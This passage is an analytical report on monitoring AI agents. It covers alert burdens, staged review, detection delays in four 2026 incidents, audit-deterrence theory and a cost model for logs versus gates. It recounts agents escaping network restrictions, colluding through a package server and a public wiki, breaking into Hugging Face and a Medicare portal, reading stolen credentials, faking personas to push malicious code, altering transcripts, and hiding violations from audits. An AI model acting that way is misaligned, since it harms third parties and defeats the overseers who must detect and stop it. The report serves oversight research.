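The burden of false alerts depends on who receives them. A central team would need weeks to review 10,000 of them. If users instead receive the alerts for their own runs, as with OpenAI's pausing monitor, each user would see one false alert per hundred runs and could often dismiss it in seconds because they know what they asked for. But a user with ten runs a day would wait about three years on average for a real alert and see around 110 false ones first. By then, they might be dismissing alerts by habit.

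The false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Even a rate of 0.4% per tool call gives a session with 26 harmless calls about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may well be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure.

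### How staged review helps

The usual remedy is to run a quick monitor on everything and a slower, more careful one on whatever the first flags. In auto mode, the first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and errs towards blocking, so it misses 6.6% of overeager actions but flags 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second stage reasons about the flagged calls and clears most of them, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary calls but raises misses to 17% of overeager actions.

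The second stage dismisses about 95% of false alarms and keeps about 89% of real ones. If we add a second monitor of roughly that quality to the million runs, and then a careful person with the same accuracy, we get the following results.

| After review by | Bad runs still flagged | Harmless runs still flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
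| Second monitor | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Careful person | 73 | 25 | 74% |

The second monitor makes the person's job feasible. At ten minutes per run, reading everything the first monitor flagged would take almost 1,700 hours, compared with 97 for what remains after the second. Each stage also misses some bad runs that later stages can't recover, so the whole system finds 73 of the 100. The calculation assumes that a harmless run flagged by the first monitor is no more likely than any other harmless run to be flagged by the second, which is optimistic if both use similar models.

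Assuming a careful reviewer is also optimistic. If the reviewer recognised only 40% of the bad runs, about the share of defects that the programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the system would find 32. The human readers in *Hearsay* caught only 37% of altered records, even when asked specifically to look for them. Staged review works best if the final reviewer has enough time and a clear question to answer.

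More alerts can also make the last stage worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that referring too many actions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. Anthropic's test indicates the scale. If seeing too many prompts lowers a person's catch rate from 17% to 5%, those prompts must contain 3.4 times as many dangerous commands for the person to stop the same number.

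When auto mode's classifier blocks a call, it doesn't alert the user at first. Claude receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets involved after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or when Claude asks. A false alarm then only makes Claude retry once, so even a low share of real alerts is tolerable. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. However, a user may never hear about a single refused attempt that they would have wanted to know about.

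### Finding what the monitors missed

Reading a sample of runs can reveal common problems that nobody thought to look for. The UK AI Security Institute had 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, many longer than 10,000 words. Staff first read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then used text searches, message counts and AI models to measure how common those features were. They found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting an apology hundreds of times instead of an answer. Its success rate had therefore understated what it could do.

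Rare problems are much harder to find by reading a random sample. In the million runs, the first monitor misses ten bad ones, which are among about 990,000 runs that raised no alert. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the ten. A company could read that many every month, find nothing, and still not know whether its monitor catches 90% of bad runs or 50%. It can learn more by planting known bad actions and counting how many the monitor flags, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but the result is only reliable if the planted actions resemble real ones.

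## How long detection took in the incidents of 2026

A monitor can recognise an unwanted action but raise the alarm too late to prevent any harm. How often this happens depends on the detection delay, the time between an action and when a responsible person learns of it. Experiments that last an hour or two reveal little about this delay, but four incidents between May and July 2026 left enough dated evidence to estimate it. In each, AI agents took actions on other people's computer systems that nobody had asked for. The organisations running the agents took between a few days and almost eight weeks to find out, and one affected party took twelve weeks.

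### Hugging Face and the warnings before the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a service hosted inside the company. Agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could leave each other messages there. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the main dates in UTC.

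| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a file | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
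| 4–5 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Security staff opened an incident, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt Artifactory. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials at 12:03. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

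The length of the delay depends on who counts as a responsible person. One team at OpenAI noticed something wrong about two weeks after the first note. On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. But the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, so they treated the outage as a security flaw to repair. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of these early signals should have led to an earlier response. The alert on 27 June came quickly, within a day of the agents gaining administrator control. The weeks of delay came afterwards, because the people who saw each sign either judged it harmless or did not pass it to someone who could stop the tests.

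On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the intrusion to the agents three days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the evidence, and *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a similar split for harms by agents in general. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

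Hugging Face had detected its intrusion much faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses AI models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and a combination of such signals exposed the intrusion. Internal data was first taken from its servers early on 11 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline from the company in which the last recovered action dates from the afternoon of 13 July, about two and a half days later. Much of that period fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed it down somewhat.

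After the alert on 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, gained full control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account for themselves.

### Plans that nobody was reading

The agents had been describing what they were doing all along. The agent that left the first note had considered in its reasoning text whether it could communicate that way, and thought it probably wouldn't work. In July, another wrote: "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." One of the agents that refused to join in wrote that others on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and that this was clearly unethical, so anyone who read that transcript alone would have learned of the attack.

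OpenAI's monitors, which read reasoning text, covered many of its training runs for advanced models and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that keeping an eye on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". That seems right for these evaluations, which tested hacking with the usual safeguards reduced.

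Nian and colleagues measure latency as the time until a violation can be determined from the record. By that measure, latency in this incident would have been close to zero, because the plans were in the transcripts from the moment the agents wrote them. Detection took nine days, even if the count starts with the first data from Hugging Face's servers, because the people who could have acted on the transcripts were not reading them.

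OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the new message board appeared two and a half days before any data was taken from Hugging Face's servers, and the reasoning was very explicit. But OpenAI made the estimate knowing about the incident, which it had studied to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour in its review of past runs. It doesn't explain how much that hindsight affected the estimate. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the on-call staff diagnosed the problem correctly but let the run continue.

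### Reading the record afterwards

After a company detects an incident, it still has to find out what happened. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI with roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

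The researchers could not read all the data in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These AI readers made the investigation possible but were often unreliable. One missed a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an episode in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

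Wijk and colleagues checked what they could of the AI readers' output, which ran to well over a thousand pages, but could not rule out that a reader had lied to them. The readers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers worried that reading about collusion might make the model more inclined to collude. They found no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have spotted one.

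Agents had altered some of the transcripts, and the record had other faults. Each transcript gave an approximate start and end but no times for individual actions, a serious gap in judging how early somebody could have known. The researchers estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, a day after the agents gained wide control of its research systems. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had edited the board, but a faster response would have removed the opportunity.

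Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models' safety filters blocked the material, unable to distinguish an investigator studying attack commands from an attacker writing them. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Other organisations would benefit from having such a model ready before an incident.

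### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data at around 4 to 5 am.

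The known damage was small. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail reports that the defence minister said the site held only aggregated data.

Neither side's systems raised a timely alarm. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs. The review was possible only because OpenAI still had the records. If it had deleted them after a month, the break-in might never have been discovered.

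The portal may have produced an earlier warning sign. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had refused the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the refusals. An alarm can detect a burst of refused requests before dawn, although ordinary web crawlers may also trigger it. Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

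OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the access. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the cybersecurity team opened it almost 36 hours later, on the 84th day. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after OpenAI's agent had found it. Anyone else who found it during those 88 days could have used it too. OpenAI's staff had known for at least 29 of those days before they sent the email.

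### The wiki incident

In this case the agents left a record of their activity on a public website. OpenAI gave them a timed research task that required reading the web, and blocked them from writing to it. They found a way to write anyway, and exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions on DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting on DSEwiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam.

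The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ". According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The posts stopped suddenly on 22 June, apart from a brief burst in early July, and the moderator needed another five weeks to repair the site.

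The affected party had therefore noticed within nine days, apparently sooner than OpenAI did. The moderator could see that something was filling the wiki with text, but not who was running it or whom to ask to stop it. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports that some agents signed themselves with names like "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can type such a name. An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would have helped the moderator far more than thousands of readable posts.

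OpenAI probably found out by 21 June. The wiki received visits from thirteen of the company's IP addresses that day, and the posts dropped off the next day. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits NDTV's report, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had known for weeks before the story became public.

The story became public on 4 September, when four outside researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found the activity while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour elsewhere. The moderator had deleted thousands of pages, but DSEwiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild the deleted pages from the edit history. They counted about 18,000 posts. Some deleted pages on the sites the agents used cannot be recovered, and the researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning. They could not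 tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The shortest response came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

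In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

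That hour was only the response time. The unwanted actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it found the activity "after the fact", through general security monitoring rather than monitoring built for the test. Detection was also partly luck, because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. An agent that contacted the same people through an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

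### Comparing the delays

| Incident | First known action | The organisation running the agents found out | The affected party found out | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | By 13 July, after about 2 days | Hugging Face's security data, then stolen credentials in the agents' files |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, within 54 days | 11 September, after 84 days | OpenAI's stored records of past runs |
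| Wiki | 24 May | Probably by 21 June, within 28 days | 2 June, after 9 days | The flood of new pages, then the edit history |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July, within about 3 days | During the run, when someone challenged the code | Monitoring of outgoing traffic |

In three of the four cases, the first useful evidence came from a system outside the agents' own harness. This supports the argument for an outside ledger, though mostly for the practical reason that people were monitoring the network traffic, the servers and the wiki but not routinely reading the transcripts. The transcripts became essential later. AISI's traffic alert pointed to one machine, and only a search through all 122 runs revealed the other unwanted actions.

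The delays in the table probably understate how long detection takes, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. An unwanted action that nobody has noticed in an old transcript has no detection date, so it isn't in the table. The Medicare case went unnoticed in this way until August, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

All four cases were also research or testing runs, mostly with weaker safeguards than a commercial product has. No ordinary user was following a response stream, so the cases can't show whether one would have noticed anything. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the setting matters a great deal. The models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's products, and Auto-review would have flagged most of the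 dangerous actions in each run the company tested. Those results are preliminary and concern a failure that OpenAI already understood.

Ordinary users, such as the tenant whose assistant forwarded the payslip, also lack the security teams that OpenAI and AISI employ and the complete transcripts that both could search once they suspected something. One email to a broker creates no unusual traffic either, so the delay in detecting it could easily be longer than any in the table.

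### When the people affected heard about it

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised that its agents might be responsible. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its account, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, a week after the alert. Disclosure took much longer in the other two cases. Services Australia waited at least four weeks to hear about the break-in after OpenAI had documented it. In the wiki incident, OpenAI publicly acknowledged what had happened on 5 September, about 11 weeks after the visits from its addresses and a day after the researchers had published.

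Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face break-in and made a very bad decision by keeping quiet. Mowshowitz wants disclosure to be mandatory, so that AI companies can't choose whether to reveal such events. OpenAI responded that the industry has no clear standard for what to report, when and how, and promised to set out its own approach.

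The company's task is difficult because a review of billions of runs may turn up many possible incidents, and staff must check each one before they alarm a government. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company was prioritising cases by severity and adding people. Altman also said that when an agent finds a flaw in another company's system, that company should decide whether to publish it. This is a reasonable argument against announcing an unrepaired flaw publicly, but it doesn't justify keeping the flaw from its owner, who needs to know about it to repair it. In the wiki case, even a short note to the moderator in June would have explained where the 18,000 posts were coming from.

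How quickly notice of a breach reaches the right people also depends on the recipient. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from strangers, which Services Australia checked once a day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A known contact on each side would have saved some of that time at almost no cost.

### OpenAI's new alert and halt rules

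OpenAI has since changed what it monitors and how quickly staff must respond. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The system passes possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. By August, the system covered all training and testing that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. The August system added about 20% to the computing required for the activity it monitored.

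OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system identifies a concern. For the most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages people at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff who are unsure about an alert would have to pause the test unless they had a good enough reason to continue. In June, the on-call staff seem to have decided there wasn't a good enough reason to stop the test. The agents' use of the package service as a message board would not have been a good enough reason to continue it. However, the rule would have applied in June only if OpenAI had ranked that alert among the most serious. On 19 July, it would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored passwords and keys. The drawback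 is that unresolved false alarms will interrupt research.

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, an internal model was practising searches on an offline system when it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It asked a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop failed and staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models.

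NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes the company's remedy for the last step, a central system called Control Room. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before generating output. Once staff order a stop, Control Room refuses further requests from that job, so stopping it doesn't require the agent's cooperation. The job can take up to 35 seconds to halt after the order because the software stores each permission briefly instead of asking every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

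If every step works, an action that the monitor flags at once could therefore continue for about an hour: 30 minutes for the notice, 30 for the decision and 35 seconds for the halt. At Hugging Face, more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the first command that an agent ran on the company's servers, so a halt within an hour would have been soon enough to prevent most of the damage. The agent in the Medicare portal took roughly an hour and might have finished just as the order to halt came.

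## When a record can stand in for a barrier

An alert that comes too late to stop an agent is still useful if someone can undo the damage, or if the risk of discovery deters people from causing it. Some computer scientists have long argued that society relies on repair and deterrence more than on locks. If the same is true for AI agents, a good record could often replace a barrier.

### Locks and police

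Most houses are easy to break into, as Butler Lampson points out in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004). A burglar weighs the gain against the risk and severity of punishment, so a lock only has to put off casual intruders. Safe deposit boxes are much more secure, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people keep only a few things in them. Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention. In a 2009 essay on usable security, he adds that very permissive access is acceptable if an audit trail lets people deal with misbehaviour afterwards.

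*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) applies the same reasoning to personal data. Its model is US credit-reporting law, which lets bureaus analyse people's data freely but restricts how anyone may use the results. Consumers can see their own records, and a bureau that breaks the rules faces stiff penalties. On this view, the worst wrong in the payslip case would be a stranger using the payslip to apply for a loan, rather than the forward itself.

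Weitzner and colleagues accept that visibility alone doesn't guarantee compliance. They think people mostly follow rules because society often makes following them easier than breaking them, and because people who break them know they may be held accountable.

Lampson names two limits that are important for agents. Backups can restore altered or deleted data, but they can't restore secrecy, and nobody can make the broker forget the tenant's salary. Punishment requires someone who can impose it. Lampson notes that avoiding mistakes is more important in national security, where no police or courts can reach the attackers.

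### Whom a record can deter

Under the definition in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011), punishment must leave a violator worse off than if the violation had never happened. A thief who sells a stolen book for $5,000 and pays a $1,000 fine is still $4,000 better off, so the fine is too small.

A log can deter companies and people because they can end up worse off if it reveals misconduct. If a log shows that a mail assistant never asked for the required approval, the developer may have to pay compensation and may lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the software before anyone looks. An employee who thinks of using an agent to copy a colleague's files has a similar reason to hesitate if the log includes the user's name.

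*AgentCity* (2026) tries to extend this to agents that do business with each other, by having each agent lock up a deposit that it can lose for misconduct. In one version, a high-risk task requires a deposit of $376,259, which the agent gets back if it completes the task. The paper acknowledges that its prototype's much smaller deposits would deter nobody when real money is at risk, and that only participants with cheap capital could afford the large ones. Whoever runs the agent would usually provide the money, so the deposit mainly gives them a reason to supervise it.

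It is much less clear that a record can deter the AI model itself, which has no savings or career to lose. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and doubts that a powerful AI outside human control would respond this way. The tenant's mail assistant is still under the control of its developer, who can retrain it and give it a lower score for bad behaviour. In practice, whether a record deters the assistant depends on whether expecting a low score changes what it does.

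Expecting to be checked seems to change how AI agents behave, though not always for the better. Gans and Holden (2026) note in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to defeat a check on their methods that OpenAI's grader never made. A model also hid more of its shortcuts after Google accidentally penalized its written reasoning.

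*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares the year's incidents with theories from criminology. It finds a useful parallel in restrictive deterrence, in which the threat of punishment changes how people offend more than whether they do. The theories that best fit the incidents concern opportunities, goals and organisational controls. Those about opportunities and controls may also be easier to apply to machines because they require no assumptions about motives.

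Deterrence also depends on what the agents believe. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) represents the Hugging Face agents as a crowd in which each one responds to the overall behaviour of the rest. Agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would come to think detection less likely, so the threat would weaken unless they saw some agents get caught. A barrier that makes the target unreachable works whatever the agents believe. This is probably the best reason to trust a barrier over a threat when the potential offender is a model.

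### When more audits mean better-hidden violations

The economists Gans and Holden examine when random audits could still work. They assume that an AI provider sets the agent's objective and commits to auditing some share of the agent's runs. Given the known odds of an audit, the agent chooses whether to break a rule and, if it does, how much effort to put into hiding it.

The starting point is Gary Becker's 1968 argument that people obey when the expected punishment exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if punishments are severe. Courts can't fine people more than they own, but an AI provider can in principle write a penalty of any size into the training objective.

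In simplified notation, let $G$ be the agent's gain from a violation, $k$ the cost to the agent of concealing it, $q$ the chance that an audit still finds it, $S$ the penalty and $a$ the share of runs that the provider audits. A violation doesn't pay if, for every available way of concealing it,

$$a\,q\,S \ge G-k$$

Suppose an audit always finds an open violation, and that for 2 points the agent can reduce that chance to 20%. The penalty is 20 points. Here is what two agents with different gains would do:

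| Gain from the violation | Share of runs audited | The agent's best choice | Chance that the provider catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 10% | Violate openly | 10% |
| 2.5 points | 20% | Obey | No violation |
| 10 points | 10% | Violate openly | 10% |
| 10 points | 20% | Violate and conceal | 4% |

Doubling the audits stops the agent with little to gain. The other agent earns 6 points on average from an open violation and 7.2 from a concealed one, so it starts to conceal, and the provider catches it less than half as often as before. This illustrates Gans and Holden's main prediction that more audits deter some violations, while those that remain are better hidden. A company whose audits found fewer violations might wrongly conclude that its agents had improved.

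With a penalty of 1,000 points, auditing one run in twenty would deter both agents. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be greater than the loss of the task's reward.

If erasing all the evidence took 3 points from the agent with 10 points to gain, the agent would still come out 7 points ahead, however large the penalty was. The provider would then have to protect the evidence, increase the points lost by concealment or reduce the gain from violating. An outside ledger helps because it makes evidence harder to erase, even if nobody reads most of it.

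Advance knowledge of the audits would cause a similar problem. If the agent could give up 1 point to find out whether its run would be audited, it could violate safely in the 95% of runs that weren't and gain 8.5 points on average. A larger penalty would make no difference, so rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends using random audits as well as audits triggered by an alarm, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

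Gans and Holden argue that at Hugging Face the evidence held up but the other two conditions failed. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. Stopping earned no credit, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than stopping, and agents that believed they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. Giving agents some credit for stopping would have helped, for much the same reason Weitzner and colleagues want compliance to be easier than violation.

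These results are theoretical and depend on agents responding to a penalty as the provider intends. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that an agent may give up nothing of its own if it uses the provider's resources for concealment. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study incentives for agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know, which is closer to the real situation. They use the fact that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. Their examples are still stylised. For now, this kind of theory is more useful for understanding how audits fail than for estimating how often they would succeed.

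### What a record and a gate would cost

A record that doesn't deter the agent is useful only if it helps people recover from the damage. A simple calculation shows when that help is enough for the record to stand in for a barrier.

Let $p$ be the chance that a run contains a bad action and $L$ the loss it causes. With a log and no gate, someone detects the action in time with probability $d$ and recovers a share $r$ of the loss. The expected cost per run is

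$$C_{\text{log}} = p\,L\,(1-d\,r)$$

A gate misses a share $m$ of bad actions. It also wrongly blocks a share $f$ of harmless runs, and each false block costs $c$:

$$C_{\text{gate}} = p\,m\,L + (1-p)\,f\,c$$

If a developer uses both, the log helps with the bad actions that the gate misses:

$$C_{\text{both}} = p\,m\,L\,(1-d\,r) + (1-p)\,f\,c$$

As an illustration, suppose one run in 1,000 contains a bad action, someone detects half of these in time, and 80% of the loss is then recoverable. Suppose also that the gate misses 10% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless runs, which is Aegis's false-alarm rate. Each false block costs $2, or two minutes of a user's time at $60 an hour.

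| Loss from a bad action | Log only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6.00 | $1.02 | $0.62 |
| $20 | 1.2 cents | 2.6 cents | 2.5 cents |

For the large loss, the gate is clearly worth its false alarms, and adding the log cuts the cost by another 40 cents. For the small loss, nearly all of the gate's cost comes from interrupting harmless work. The two controls cost the same at a loss of about $48. If bad actions were ten times rarer, that figure would rise to about $480, because the gate would prevent fewer losses but still block as many harmless runs.

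Recoverability alone can decide between a log and a barrier. If $d \times r$ is at least $1-m$, which is 0.9 here, the log is cheaper however large the loss. Detecting 95% of bad edits in time and reversing 95% of the damage would meet that threshold. If $r$ is zero, as it nearly is for the payslip, even instant detection recovers nothing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes one gate decision per run. If a gate checked all 300 calls in a long run and wrongly blocked 1.2% of them, the false blocks would cost about $7.20. The gate would cost more than the log alone even if the potential loss were $10,000. Developers should therefore reserve gates that interrupt the user for the few calls that can do serious harm.

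The formula also understates the cost of a log because it leaves out the cost of detection. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) uses the Hugging Face investigation to show how expensive it can be to read agents' records. The investigation's computing bill came to roughly $300 per transcript, although that included analysis of the message board. A routine monitor would cost far less per run, but people would have to deal with its alerts. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially when human reviewers are scarce.

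The values are also not independent. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, keeping human reviewers attentive becomes more expensive as AI makes fewer errors. A better model would lower $p$, but it could also lower $d$ if the employer didn't spend more on keeping reviewers attentive.

Recovery also depends on when detection happens. Suppose the total chance of detection is still 50%, but split into a 20% chance within the first hour, when 80% of the loss is recoverable, and a 30% chance later, when only 10% is recoverable. The average recovery falls from 40% of the loss to 19%, and the log-only cost for a $10,000 loss rises from $6 to $8.10. With delays of days to weeks, as in the incidents of 2026, the 10% recovery rate would often apply.

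The saving from using both controls depends on reviewers detecting the gate's misses as often as other bad actions. They may not, because an action that passes the gate by looking authorised may look authorised to a reviewer too. If the chance of detection fell to 10% for these actions, the combined cost for the $10,000 loss would be 94 cents, only slightly less than the cost with the gate alone.

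An average also doesn't show who bears the losses or how large each one is. The tenant bears most of the loss from the payslip, while the developer hears the complaints about false blocks, so a developer that considered only the effects on itself would install too few gates. A small business might survive a thousand losses of $20 but not a single loss of $20,000, even though the totals are the same.

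An investigator who finds a bad action in an audit log can trace its cause, and the developer can then fix the problem for every later run. The log can't recover a payslip that an agent has wrongly forwarded, but it may help prevent a hundred more from being forwarded.

### Sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them

The same agent can need a barrier for one action and only a record for the next. The most useful questions are whether someone can reverse the action and how quickly any harm would follow.

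| Action | Can someone reverse it? | When does the harm follow? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | No, but reading alone often does no harm | Usually when the content goes somewhere else | Keep passwords and unrelated private files out of reach, and log the rest |
| Editing versioned files | Almost completely | When somebody runs or publishes the change | A record, with review before publication |
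| Sending | Rarely | Within seconds | Drafts, or approval for new recipients and sensitive attachments |
| Paying | Often, through a refund or dispute | Minutes to days | A spending cap and a notice, with approval above the cap |
| Deleting | Yes, if a copy exists beyond the agent's reach | At once, if anything depends on the data | A recoverable bin, with approval for permanent deletion |
| Changing permissions | The setting, but not what happens in the meantime | As soon as anyone uses the new access | Approval every time, plus a record |

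A mail assistant may open hundreds of messages, so asking the user to approve each one would make it useless. Limiting in advance what it can access takes less of the user's attention. Once it has read something private, a barrier is better placed where the assistant could send that content elsewhere.

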